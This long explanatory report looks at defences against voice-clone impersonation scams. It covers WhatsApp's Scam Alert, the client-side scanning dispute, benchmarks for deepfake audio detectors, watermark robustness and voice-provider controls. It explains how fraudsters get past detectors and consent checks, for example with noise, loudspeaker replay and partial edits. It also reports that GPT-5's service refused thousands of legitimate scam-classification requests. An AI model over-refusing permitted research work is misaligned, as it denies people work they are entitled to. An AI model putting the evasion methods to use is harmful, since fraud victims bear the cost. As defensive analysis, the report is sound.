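Scam Alert is best suited to **new-account impersonation**. The fake Katie writes from a number Helen has not saved, and the broken phone, the deadline and the request for secrecy all appear in the text. KBY Technologies considers a "Hi Mum" message from a new number exactly what the feature should catch. The location WhatsApp displays could also help.

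However, the protection could end before the fraudster asks for money. Scam Alert examines only messages from non-contacts, so it would stop checking the fraudster's messages if Helen saved the number as "Katie new phone", as a parent might.

Voice notes are another gap, because Meta describes a text classifier and does not mention recordings. If the fraudster typed only a greeting and described the accident, the lawyer and the deadline in a voice note, the classifier might not detect the scam. A phone could transcribe the recording and classify the words, which would work equally well on cloned and human voices. Detecting that a voice is synthetic requires different software.

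In **hijacked-account impersonation**, the message comes from an account the victim has already saved as a contact. Malwarebytes warns that Scam Alert may never appear in such cases, and gives the example of a "vote for my friend" campaign that spreads through compromised accounts. The alert presumably would not have appeared for the Hong Kong businessman who got messages from his father's account.

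Scam Alert might still prevent some hijackings at an earlier stage. If a phishing message like those from Hong Kong's fake WhatsApp service centre arrives on WhatsApp from an unknown number, the model might warn the account's owner, which would also protect all of the owner's contacts.

A text classifier has nothing to examine in a **live cloned call** unless the fraudster also sends messages. Google's call tool could detect a demand for money, but only in an ordinary phone call from a number outside the contact list. Malwarebytes reported in 2025 that WhatsApp warns users who share their screen during a video call with an unknown contact. That helps against a caller who wants to watch someone log in to a bank, but not against one who relies only on a cloned voice.

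### The dispute over scanning on the phone

Searching messages on the user's device before encryption or after decryption is often called client-side scanning. Cryptographers and privacy groups have opposed it for years. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos on iPhones for known images of child sexual abuse before they were uploaded to iCloud, and to report accounts with enough matches. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues responded in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) that a system built to search for one kind of content can later search for others, and that governments would press for this. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

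In the European Union, the dispute has also centred on child sexual abuse material. The European Commission proposed a law in May 2022 that would let authorities order messaging services to search for such material, including in encrypted chats. A service that cannot read messages on its servers would in practice have to search them on the phone. The European Parliament's position of November 2023 exempted end-to-end encrypted communications. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a negotiating position that dropped compulsory scanning and kept voluntary scanning, but left compulsion open to later review.

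None of those proposals was about fraud, but a duty to scan for scams could grow out of rules such as Singapore's, which require "all reasonable steps" against some kinds of impersonation. Once WhatsApp has shown that a phone can check messages with little computing power, a regulator could call such checks a reasonable step, and an encrypted service would find it harder to argue that they are technically impossible.

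Meta's answer is that users choose whether to run Scam Alert, that it reports nothing automatically, and that anyone can inspect the model.

WhatsApp users can currently choose whether to run scam warnings on their phones, but that choice depends on a setting the company can change. Google turned its own message warnings on by default, and WhatsApp could do the same in an update. A law could also remove the choice.

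A more important difference is that Apple's plan would have automatically sent evidence about users to the company, whereas Scam Alert shows its result to the person who received the message. If the model wrongly flags Katie's real new number, Helen sees an unnecessary warning, but neither Meta nor the police learn anything about Katie. Many of the harms critics fear depend on someone outside the chat receiving a report.

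Meta would have to change the app itself to add such reports, but the ledger records versions of the model, not the app. Researchers could look for the change by examining the app's code and network traffic, as some did before the beta. Meta also plans to publish the software that processes the counts, according to InfoQ's *Whatsapp Tests on Device ML for Scam Detection with Privacy Preserving Analytics*.

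Public inspection makes secret changes much riskier for Meta, but it is less useful against open ones. A government that ordered WhatsApp to search for banned political slogans might not mind the new model appearing on a ledger. Researchers also cannot test every possible message, so they could miss a model that reacts to a few unusual phrases as well as to scams.

The critics' argument is also limited, because WhatsApp's app has always had to decrypt messages to display them, and a government could order it to search them whether or not Scam Alert existed. Scam Alert does add a working way to deliver and update a model on a very large number of phones. That makes wider scanning easier to introduce, though the ledger makes it harder to do so secretly or against one person.

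Google's reported extension would raise a further problem because the operating system's maker would examine messages from apps whose developers had not agreed to it. Signal could publish all its code and still not control a scanner that read its notifications. nextpit expects users to be able to turn the warnings off for individual apps. The recipient would then decide whether to use them, but the sender would have no way to know whether a scanner was running.

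## Tests of software that detects cloned voices

Scam Alert works on text, so it can't assess the sobbing voice note that Helen received. Other software examines the sound itself. Researchers have tested such detectors for over a decade, but mostly on clean recordings, without the compression and noise of real messaging.

### From sound wave to verdict

A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 for each second of speech. According to King, all current detectors process it in two stages. The first stage extracts features, such as how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Engineers designed the older features by hand, while many newer ones come from large neural networks trained on genuine speech. In the second stage, a classifier combines the features into a score, and the software labels the recording synthetic if the score passes a threshold.

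The best detectors rely mainly on faint traces that speech generators leave in the waveform, rather than on odd phrasing or a wrong accent. Fraudsters can hide these traces. King describes researchers who defeated detectors by adding noise or by replacing perfect digital silence with the recorded sound of an empty room. A new generator may also leave traces that were not in a detector's training data. Some detectors failed on generators they had been trained on, after changes as small as a different random seed.

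The threshold determines which mistakes a detector makes. Suppose it scores 100 genuine voice notes and 100 clones from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those more likely to be synthetic:

| Threshold | Genuine notes flagged | Clones missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 35 |

The **equal error rate** is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses cloned voices as often as it flags real ones, in percentage terms. Here it is 8%. This measure makes detectors easy to compare, but researchers find the threshold using the correct labels for the test recordings, while a phone has to use a threshold chosen in advance.

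The equal error rate can also hide large differences at stricter thresholds. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) tested a Microsoft detector on several public collections. Its equal error rates on two of them were close, at 3.3% and 3.8%. When the researchers allowed the detector to flag only 1% of genuine clips, it missed 6.7% of the fakes in the first collection and 33.8% in the second. The stricter threshold is more relevant to Helen, because nearly all the voice notes she receives are genuine.

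### From laboratory fakes to social media

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition that produced the second of those collections. The test set has 138,688 genuine clips and 542,086 fakes made by 16 methods that were absent from the training data. The people who made the fakes tuned them against existing detectors. Two well-known detectors that the organisers supplied as baselines had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best entry achieved 2.59% using outside data and a pretrained speech model.

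However, the winning entry's scores were poorly calibrated. It would have accepted every fake at the threshold the organisers had set in advance, which they based on how serious they assumed each type of mistake to be.

Detectors did much worse on recordings from real use. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. AASIST, one of the two ASVspoof baselines, had been almost perfect on an older test but did slightly worse than chance on this one. The best of eight commercial audio detectors was right 89% of the time. That figure may be too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the hardest clips.

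Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, found a similar drop on 24,529 clips of public figures from seven social media platforms. Eleven existing detectors had equal error rates between 40% and 50%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. One of them had an error rate of 0.15% on a 2019 laboratory test. Retraining it on more varied speech reduced its error on the new clips from 49.4% to 27.65% at best.

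Commercial detectors now do considerably better. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ARCAS detector had an equal error rate of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5 and 11.05% on ML-ITW. At its normal threshold, ARCAS caught 79% of the ML-ITW fakes and flagged 4.3% of the genuine clips. The researchers work for Neural Defend, which sells the detector, but they used complete public test sets. They also quote results from *Speech DF Arena* (2025), an academic leaderboard on which four rival products score between 0.38% and 0.79% on ASVspoof 5 recordings.

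Detectors still miss many fakes that alter only part of a recording. In one test, ARCAS caught 99.97% of wholly synthetic clips, but only 27% of clips in which 10–25% of the speech was fake and 4% of clips in which less than 10% was fake. A fraudster using a supplier's hijacked account could change only the bank account number in a genuine voice note.

### Compression, noise and short clips

Apps compress speech before sending it. Selvarajan and colleagues list WhatsApp, Zoom and Discord as typical users of Opus, a compression method designed for speech and music. Opus saves space by discarding details that listeners are unlikely to miss, which may include the traces of cloning that a detector needs. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that Opus impaired detectors even at 256 kilobits per second, although the speech still sounded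 good. ASVspoof 5 used Opus at 30 kilobits per second or less.

The loss of accuracy from compression depends heavily on how the detector was trained. The detector in *Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors* (2026) was trained without compressed speech. Its equal error rate was 3.97% on uncompressed audio and 26.18% after Opus compression. *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports a rate of 0.29% on Opus for a detector designed for degraded calls. ARCAS scored 0.14% on standard Opus audio and 0.29% on a lower-bandwidth version.

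Selvarajan and colleagues tested ARCAS on files that the ASVspoof organisers had compressed with Opus. They conclude that it catches a clone sent over WhatsApp as reliably as one in a clean file, but none of the files had gone through WhatsApp. A real call also involves noise suppression, echo cancellation and lost data packets.

In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) came closer to real conditions by playing genuine and synthetic speech into live calls between two computers and recording what arrived. They used seven services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram, but not WhatsApp or Signal. Telegram's calls are end-to-end encrypted. The table shows equal error rates for one detector design after different kinds of training.

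| Training audio | Original files | After a call |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset with the best result on calls | 33.9% | 34.0% |
| The project's original files | 5.4% | 13.8% |
| The project's call recordings | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Matched pairs of both | 4.8% | 6.8% |

In the last row, the researchers trained the detector to treat each speech sound similarly before and after the call, which halved the error on calls compared with training only on original files. The first row is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar material, because the other three versions were trained on recordings made by the same project.

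Background sound causes further errors. In the *Deepfake-Eval-2024* tests, noise reduced the accuracy of retrained detectors by 7.7%. Music reduced it by 17.9% and made the detectors miss many more fakes. A fraudster could easily add the sounds of traffic or a hospital corridor to Katie's voice note, and either would suit the story about an injured cyclist.

Short clips give a detector less evidence. *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting* (2026) presents a model for clips of half a second to two seconds that outperformed nine earlier models on degraded audio. Short clips can also cause false alarms. In one of the ARCAS tests, nine of the 16 genuine clips wrongly flagged were short voice samples from a speech generator's demonstration page.

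### Clones played through a loudspeaker

The simplest way to put a cloned voice into a voice note is to play it on a laptop while recording the note on a phone. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone alter the sound. *ReplayFactor* (2026) shows that loudspeakers weaken frequencies above 4 kHz and that each loudspeaker does so differently. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) found that re-recording made fakes pass as genuine.

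ARCAS detected 99.8% of the original fakes in a collection called EchoFake, but only 57.6% after someone had replayed and re-recorded them. For fakes involving one Samsung phone, the rate was 43.8%. A lower threshold would have caught more replayed fakes but also flagged more genuine recordings. ARCAS's equal error rate on replayed audio was 16.3%. A research model trained on EchoFake's replays had an equal error rate of 0.27% on similar recordings, compared with 10.8% for ARCAS. The research model's rate rose to 11.9% with new speakers, generators and equipment.

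Delgado and colleagues tested detection of cloned voices in realistic phone calls. Eighty people played honest customers and fraudsters in conversations with bank call-centre staff, using cloning tools of their choice. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the main detector caught 88.2% of clones fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. This is the strongest evidence here about fraud in conversation, though results may differ for encrypted apps because the study used ordinary phone calls.

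### Running a detector during a call

Software can take a few seconds to analyze a voice note, but it has to assess a call continuously as it happens. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that most detectors assume they have the complete recording. Delgado and colleagues averaged their results over checkpoints after 2 to 15 seconds of actual speech. If a detector needs 15 seconds of speech and the fake Katie says a few words between sobs, Helen could be well into the conversation before it gives a result.

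The smallest detector in the Microsoft study has 3.55 million parameters, which would take up less than 4 MB at one byte per parameter. It caught 89.4% of the clones fed to it directly, slightly more than the main detector, which is about 90 times as large. The main detector did much better on audio played through a loudspeaker.

In *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge*, Pascu, Oneata and colleagues (2026) built a small detector into a browser plug-in for journalists, so that recordings never leave the user's device. The detector ran 40% faster than AASIST and was more accurate. The ARCAS tests instead used Neural Defend's online service. Checking an encrypted call that way would mean sending Katie's decrypted voice to the company.

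There is little evidence about how much battery power voice detectors use. *DeFakeQ* (2026) reports that a detector that examines faces, not voices, used 87 milliwatts and took 25 milliseconds per frame on an Android phone. At that power, a detector running throughout a half-hour call would use about 0.3% of a typical 15-watt-hour battery, though a voice detector might use more or less.

Getting access to the call audio is probably a bigger problem. Phone operating systems generally prevent one app from recording another app's calls. WhatsApp or Signal could run a detector inside its own app, and Apple or Google could build one into the operating system. An independent developer's app could ask Helen to put the call on speaker and listen through the microphone, but it would then be analyzing a replayed copy of the sound.

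None of these studies tested a voice detector on a phone during a WhatsApp or Signal call. The figures for live cloned calls come from ordinary telephone lines, calls between computers, and processed files.

### Comparing a voice with a contact's recordings

Helen mainly wants to know whether the speaker is Katie. *Deepfake audio detection by speaker verification* (2022) proposed checking this by comparing a suspect recording with genuine recordings of the supposed speaker. Helen's phone could build a profile from Katie's old voice notes and store it on the device. The method doesn't need to recognise any particular voice generator.

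Speaker comparison is weaker against clones because cloning software is designed to produce a matching voice. In the ASVspoof 5 tests, a standard speaker-comparison system had an equal error rate of about 5% when telling different people apart, but did much worse against clones. *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection* (Salvi, Negroni and colleagues, 2025) compares individual speech sounds instead of the voice as a whole. It reports accuracy comparable to earlier methods and greater robustness. Such a comparison might reveal that a clone has lost Katie's accent.

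Combining the two approaches covers more cases:

| What Helen hears | Search for signs of synthesis | Comparison with Katie's voice |
|---|---|---|
| A clone of Katie | May flag it | May accept it |
| A stranger sobbing, with no AI | Should accept it | Should reject it |
| An old recording of Katie | Should accept it | Should accept it |
| Katie through translation software | May flag it | Depends on how well the software keeps her voice |

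In **hijacked-account impersonation**, the phone can select Katie's profile automatically because the chat is already linked to her. In **new-account impersonation**, Helen would have to select it herself. A match would not show whether the speaker was the real Katie with a new phone or a good clone of her voice. A mismatch could be a false alarm, since crying or a borrowed phone can change how Katie sounds.

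### Stolen recordings and honest synthetic speech

A scammer in Hong Kong sent a parent old voice messages from the parent's daughter, which would have passed both checks. In the EchoFake test, ARCAS accepted 99.4% of genuine speech replayed through a loudspeaker. Accepting such speech counts as correct in the benchmark, but it would not have protected the parent.

Detectors can also cast suspicion on people who use speech software honestly. King mentions services that recreate the voices of people who are losing the ability to speak, and others that change call-centre workers' accents. If Katie used an app that translated her words and spoke them in her own voice, a detector could correctly label the result synthetic and still mislead Helen about who had sent it. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) examines the related risk that detectors treat a watermark as a sign of synthesis and flag genuine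 speech that carries one.

Ordinary recordings can trigger false alarms too. ARCAS flagged 22.3% of the genuine Polish speech in one collection and 12.8% of the genuine clips from the video platform Bilibili in another. Since clones are rare among most people's voice notes, most warnings would be wrong even at much lower false alarm rates.

Neural codecs, a newer type, could make this worse. They compress speech and use a neural network to rebuild it at the other end, and many voice generators use the same components. One test set used for ARCAS consists largely of real people's speech passed through 31 neural codecs and labelled fake. For 28 of those codecs, ARCAS flagged every such clip. King expects neural codecs to spread to internet calls. If WhatsApp adopted one of those 28, a detector that behaved like ARCAS would flag Katie's real voice on every call.

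## Controls on the models that produce voices and scripts

A detector on Helen's phone can use only the sound to identify whether software produced Katie's voice. A company that hosts the cloning software knows that its software generated the audio, and it also has the reference clip, the script and whatever the customer entered at sign-up. If Helen's fraudster used such a service, the company could have stopped the fraud before Helen received anything.

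The table lists the possible controls in roughly the order a fraudster would meet them.

| Control | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|
| Identity and payment checks | Details that a fraudster cannot easily invent or steal |
| Proof of consent | A live statement from the speaker that matches the uploaded clip |
| Blocked voices | A list of protected people and a very accurate voice comparison |
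| Refusal of scam scripts | Enough context to tell a scam from a harmless text |
| Watermark | Software that looks for it where the recording ends up |
| Tracing | A copy of the recording and records that lead to a real person |
| Account ban | Evidence of abuse and a way to recognise a returning customer |

### Opening an account

In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked new customers for only a name and an email address, Claburn reported for The Register. Of the other two, ElevenLabs charged $5 for a custom clone and Resemble AI charged $1, according to NBC Miami.

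The $5 payment is more useful as a record than as a deterrent, since it is too small to stop someone who hopes to steal £3,800. A bank can link the card to a person, but it will be the wrong person if the card was stolen.

Cloning a voice with Speechify was free in the 2025 test. By July 2026 it required a plan advertised at $19 a month, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which asks regulators to act against the company. The advocacy group says Speechify charges for a full year at once, which would make the upfront price about $228. Opening an account still took only an email address, and Speechify did not check the customer's name.

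Providers could ask for an identity document. That would burden honest customers, such as someone preserving their voice before losing it to illness, and a picture of a passport is no longer strong evidence of identity. A scam network in Cambodia used ChatGPT to generate images of forged passports, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

### Proof that the speaker agrees

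For *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, Consumer Reports researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio (IT Brew, 2025). Four of the products only required them to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to use the voice.

| Product | Name and email enough to sign up? | Price of a clone | Consent check |
|---|---|---|---|
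| Descript | Yes | Free | Recording of a set consent statement |
| ElevenLabs | No | $5 | Declaration only |
| Lovo | Yes | Free | Declaration only |
| PlayHT | Yes | Free | Declaration only |
| Resemble AI | No | $1 | Recording made in real time |
| Speechify | Yes | Free | Declaration only |

The researchers passed Resemble AI's check by playing it a recording. Only Descript came close to having a real consent barrier, and IT Brew reports that Consumer Reports thought even that was easy to bypass. Descript was also among the products that asked for the least information at sign-up, so none of the six combined a good consent check with a good identity check.

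The test used one person's voice and recorded which checks each product had. It does not show how often fraudsters use these products, or how many fraudsters a stricter check would turn away.

A strong consent check requires the speaker to read a new sentence aloud. Software then has to confirm that the recording contains those words, that the voice matches the uploaded clip, and that a live person is speaking. Katie's holiday video would not pass, because it is unlikely to contain that sentence.

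According to the Consumer Federation of America, Speechify's current check gives customers a script to read but accepts a recording of any other words. Customers can also upload a file instead of reading, and then tick a box to say they have the right to use it.

Confirming that a live person is speaking is harder. In a 2024 test that Michigan Public (2024) reported, Descript, Invideo AI and Veed all required the speaker to say a specific statement, so public recordings could not be used. The researchers got past all three checks with cloned voices from services that had no such requirement, so one lax service can undermine the checks at stricter ones.

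To close that gap, a provider needs software that recognises synthetic speech, which has the weaknesses described in the previous section. Detection is easier for the provider than for Helen's phone, because the provider can require clean, uncompressed audio and ask for another sentence if the result is unclear.

### What the companies have changed

PlayHT, one of the four products that relied on a declaration, has probably closed. Biometric Update reported that Meta bought the company behind it in 2025. Ramesh's *Affected by Play AI / Play HT’s acquisition by Meta?*, which a competitor published, said the service was due to close by the end of that year.

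ElevenLabs says it now vets customers at sign-up and requires "technological verification" for its Professional Voice Cloning tool. That verification protects people only from clones made with that tool. A fraudster who needs one tearful voice note may use a quicker tool that makes a less accurate copy.

In April 2026 the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published letters from its senior Democrat, Senator Maggie Hassan, to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and Veed. Hassan cited the Consumer Reports test and a 2024 review of eight platforms by the news outlet Proof, which found that most companies made "little or no attempt" to confirm consent.

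In the letter to ElevenLabs, the senator asked how many attempts at non-consensual cloning the company had detected, and how many of those it caught only after producing the clone. Those two numbers would be much more useful for judging a consent check than a description of its features. ElevenLabs responded publicly with a general statement about its safeguards, and the other three companies did not immediately comment, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026).

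### Blocked voices

ElevenLabs also blocks the cloning of celebrities and other "high risk" voices. A provider can do this by keeping a voice profile of each protected person and comparing every uploaded clip with all the profiles.

The list has to be fairly short, because each comparison is another chance for a false match. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in 1,000 comparisons. If the errors were independent and the list had 5,000 voices, an innocent customer's clip would match at least one of them more than 99% of the time. To block only 1% of innocent customers, the software could make no more than about one false match in 500,000 comparisons.

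A blocklist could therefore protect Marco Rubio or a well-known chief executive, but not everyone with a holiday video online. Katie would not be on it, and the lawyer whose voice Fideuram's chairman thought he recognised probably would not be either.

Some services apparently do not protect even the most obvious targets from cloning. The Consumer Federation of America used Speechify's Studio product to clone Joe Biden's voice from a speech, then used the clone to recreate the message of a January 2024 robocall in which an imitation of Biden told New Hampshire residents not to vote.

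### Refusing to write or speak a scam

A voice service can check text before turning it into speech. Consumer Reports recommended that providers automatically block audio containing phrases common in scams, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. An earlier version of the ElevenLabs safety page describes software that blocks some content and sends other content to human moderators.

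The Consumer Federation of America tested Speechify with scripts from known scams, including an unpaid parcel fee, a boss who wanted gift cards, a tax demand and a grandchild in trouble. Speechify read all of them aloud in both ready-made and cloned voices. The group wants regulators to act against Speechify and chose the scripts itself, but a working filter for scam phrases should have caught at least some of them.

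A stricter filter would also block honest work. A bank might want the same script for a training video, and a novelist might give it to a character. The fake Katie's message could be even harder to judge, because a real daughter might well say she has had an accident and needs help. The service's operator knows that the customer is using a cloned voice to ask for money, but not who will hear the recording.

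Chatbots have less evidence of fraud when a scammer requests something ordinary. The network that OpenAI banned in 2026 used ChatGPT to translate and write WhatsApp and Telegram messages, some of them romantic. A request to translate "How was your day?" gives the model no reason to refuse. In December 2025 letters to AI companies, which the Joint Economic Committee published, senators warned that criminals could also use AI to collect details about their targets. Such requests can resemble normal research.

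But OpenAI's report also describes requests that should have been easier to recognise. People in the network generated legal notices, fake stock-purchase confirmations and messages impersonating the police. The models evidently did not refuse all of these, so OpenAI had to rely on finding the accounts afterwards.

The scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT every day, so its refusals had not made it useless to them. Filters can also obstruct people fighting fraud. GPT-5's service rejected thousands of the scam conversations that Lu and Butler wanted it to classify.

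### How an audio watermark works

A simple audio watermark for synthetic speech works like this:

1. The provider uses a secret key to generate a long, random-looking sequence p of +1s and −1s, with one value for each sample of sound.
2. It multiplies the sequence by a small number α, to make the pattern very quiet, and adds it to the speech x. The finished recording is y = x + αp.
3. To check a recording, a detector regenerates the sequence from the key, multiplies each sample by the matching +1 or −1, and averages the results: s = (1/N) Σ yᵢpᵢ, where N is the number of samples.
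4. If the watermark is present, s is close to α, because each value of p multiplied by itself is 1. If not, s is close to zero, because ordinary speech does not follow the random sequence.

Longer recordings are easier to check. Suppose the speech has a typical amplitude of 1 and α is 0.01. Ten seconds of sound at 16,000 samples per second gives 160,000 samples, so random fluctuations in s are typically about 1/√160,000, or 0.0025. The watermark is four times that size, so it stands out. In a two-second clip, the fluctuations rise to about 0.0056, more than half the size of the watermark.

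Newer systems use one neural network to embed the watermark and another to find it. Engineers train the two together and damage the audio in between, so that the networks learn a watermark that survives the damage. *NeuMark* (2026) explains that the watermark can also carry a message that identifies the source or the user. A "zero-bit" watermark carries no message and shows only that the recording is marked.

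### What survives compression

*VocBulwark* (2026) compares four watermarking methods after compression with Opus, which WhatsApp uses, and after processing by neural codecs. Its accuracy figures apparently give the share of hidden bits recovered correctly, in which case guessing would score about 50%.

The table also includes estimates of how often a detector would find the watermark. The estimates assume a known 32-bit pattern, independent errors, and a detector that requires at least 28 matching bits. Under that rule, an unmarked recording would pass by chance about once in 100,000 tries.

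| Method | Bits correct after Opus | Watermark found | Bits correct after neural codecs other than EnCodec | Watermark found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VocBulwark | 99.69% | over 99.9% | 95.14% | about 98% |
| Groot | 99.40% | over 99.9% | 78.50% | about 15% |
| HiFi-GANw | 90.40% | about 81% | 57.18% | under 0.1% |
| RIWF | 61.91% | about 0.1% | 70.35% | about 2% |

The estimates are rough because they average over several settings, and the comparison comes from the developers of the best-performing method. Even so, the two best methods would almost always survive Opus, while only one of them would reliably survive the neural codecs.

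*Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) explains that a neural codec converts sound into a compact learned description, simplifies it and generates a new waveform from the result. Nothing in this process ensures that a faint pattern in the original waveform will appear in the new one.

*CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) cites recent studies in which neural codecs and noise removal, both becoming routine in storage and transmission, caused existing watermarks to fail. Its own design is trained on distorted audio and uses an error-correcting code, which adds extra bits so that the detector can repair mistakes.

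Training a speech watermark with the right codec can help it remain detectable after compression by others. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) reports promising results against unfamiliar codecs after training with Mimi and SNAC, with limited loss of sound quality.

The percentages in the table do not cover cloned speech that a fraudster plays through a loudspeaker and re-records as a voice note. Re-recording made detectors that look for signs of synthesis much less effective, and it may also destroy a watermark that survives Opus compression.

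### Looking for the watermark in an encrypted chat

WhatsApp's server cannot check an encrypted voice note for a watermark, so software on Helen's phone has to look for it.

ElevenLabs offers a public classifier that checks whether its technology produced a clip. Helen would first have to suspect the voice note, then export it from the encrypted chat and upload it to the company. Few parents facing a five o'clock deadline would do that. WhatsApp could instead build a detector into its app and check every voice note automatically, much as Scam Alert checks text.

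Detecting watermarks in the app would require cooperation between companies. Each provider may use its own watermark, so the app would need a detector for each one or an agreed standard. Providers would also have to let their detectors run on billions of phones, where fraudsters could study the detectors and test recordings against them before sending.

Watermark detectors would raise far fewer false alarms than ordinary voice detectors. If a detector wrongly flagged one voice note in 100,000, someone who gets 1,000 a year would see a false match about once a century. With detectors for 20 providers, they would see one about every five years. Some correct matches would be harmless, such as a message from Katie that a translation app had spoken in her voice. If the detector found nothing, the voice could still be a clone from a service that adds no watermark.

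### Tracing, bans and what AI companies report

If Helen keeps the voice note and gives it to the police, they can ask the provider which user generated it. ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies, says ElevenLabs designed its system so that audio can be traced to the user who generated it. The provider can trace a recording by reading a user number in the watermark or by comparing the recording with its stored output. If the account has only an invented name and a disposable email address, the police may learn little more.

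An account ban can still interrupt the fraudster's work, and AI companies publish examples. OpenAI's reports describe these cases:

- In June 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) included a likely task scam from Cambodia, a type of fraud that offers money for simple online jobs.
- By October 2025 the company had disrupted networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria within three months, according to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025).
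- In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. Its operators combined manual use of ChatGPT with an automated chatbot.

The July 2026 case began with a lead from WhatsApp and shows why joint action is useful when messages are encrypted. OpenAI could see the network drafting and translating messages for chats that WhatsApp could not read. It also found records of workers' debts and fines, and conversations about escape attempts, which suggested that some of the people running the scams were trafficking victims.

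OpenAI estimates from the scammers' conversations that the network may have contacted hundreds of targets. Some conversations included claims that victims had lost thousands of dollars, but the company could not verify them and says the total loss is unknown. It does not say how many accounts it banned or how long they had been active.

So, as with WhatsApp's bans, nobody can tell how much fraud this prevented. The published cases also include only the networks that OpenAI found and chose to describe.

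Banned customers can return or switch to another provider. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after being banned. It also says that offenders increasingly use several AI models. The 2026 edition adds that they may use different models at different stages of their work, so each provider may see only a fragment of the operation, as in the Cambodian scam that Meta described.

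### Models that anyone can run

The main objection to all these controls is that a fraudster can download a voice model and run it privately. Nobody then asks for identification or consent, and the fraudster may be able to switch off any watermark. People "with even limited technical and financial means" can even clone voices in real time, according to research by the security company NCC Group that Hassan quotes.

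Many offenders will probably use whatever is easiest. Winters (2026), in *The AI Deception Machine*, told a Senate committee that the tools useful to scammers include openly advertised products as well as open-source models and "unlocked" chatbots from the dark web. A website is quicker to use than a model that needs installing. Commercial voice clones may also sound better, since players in Müller and Choong's listening game spotted them less often than fakes from one family of research systems.

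The evidence supports this reply fairly well for scripts. Scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT, and OpenAI keeps finding scam networks among its customers. The evidence is much thinner for voices. Michigan Public reports that ElevenLabs' technology produced the fake Biden robocall, but that was political interference, and one famous case is weak evidence about family-emergency scams. Published accounts of the Hong Kong and Italian frauds described earlier do not name the cloning tool.

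OpenAI's reports cannot settle the question either, because the company does not see criminals who run a model on their own computers. The best evidence would be seized equipment and fraudsters' payments to voice services, along with a count of the cases in which police found neither.

The benefit of a control depends on how many fraudsters it stops and how many of those switch to another tool. Let h be the share who use services with the control, b the share of those whom it blocks, and w the share of blocked fraudsters who switch successfully. The overall reduction is then:

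reduction = h × b × (1 − w)

Suppose that 80% of fraudsters who use cloned voices rely on such services, and the control blocks 75% of them. The number using cloned voices falls by 30% if half of those blocked switch to another tool, but by only 6% if nine in ten do. Strict checks at one company would probably produce the smaller effect, since a fraudster could open an account with a competitor in minutes.

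Some fraudsters who are blocked from cloning a voice would also continue without one. They could type the message or pay someone to cry on the phone, so cutting the number of cloned voices by 30% might not cut losses by as much.

### Voice notes, hijacked chats and live calls

In **new-account impersonation**, a voice service can require consent, check the script and mark the recording before Helen hears the fake Katie. If the fraudster only types, the voice service isn't involved, and only a chatbot provider might notice something suspicious.

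**Hijacked-account impersonation** often needs no synthetic voice. If a voice-cloning service requires only a declaration of consent, a fraudster who does want a clone can upload old voice notes from the chat. Requiring the speaker to read a newly generated sentence aloud would prevent this, because the chat history would not contain that recording.

In a live cloned call, the service has no typed script to check, so it would have to transcribe the speech and decide within moments whether to cut off the call. The watermark would have to survive noise suppression as well as compression, and Helen's phone would have to detect it while she was talking. A consent check is more promising here because it takes place before the call, when the fraudster sets up the voice.

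### Legal duties on providers

In the United States, most of these checks are voluntary. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Speechify nevertheless violates Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The group says it is unfair to offer voice cloning without checking identity or consent, and deceptive to display a script-reading check that accepts any words.

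Speechify could invoke Section 230, the law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users publish. But according to the complaint, Speechify's own software creates the cloned audio, so the company does more than host someone else's content. That distinction would matter to every hosted voice service, though regulators might not pursue the case.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has moved away from holding toolmakers responsible. In 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that critics said enabled fake reviews. According to a law-firm analysis that Winters cites, this limited liability for supplying the means of deception. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* called on the agency to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals.

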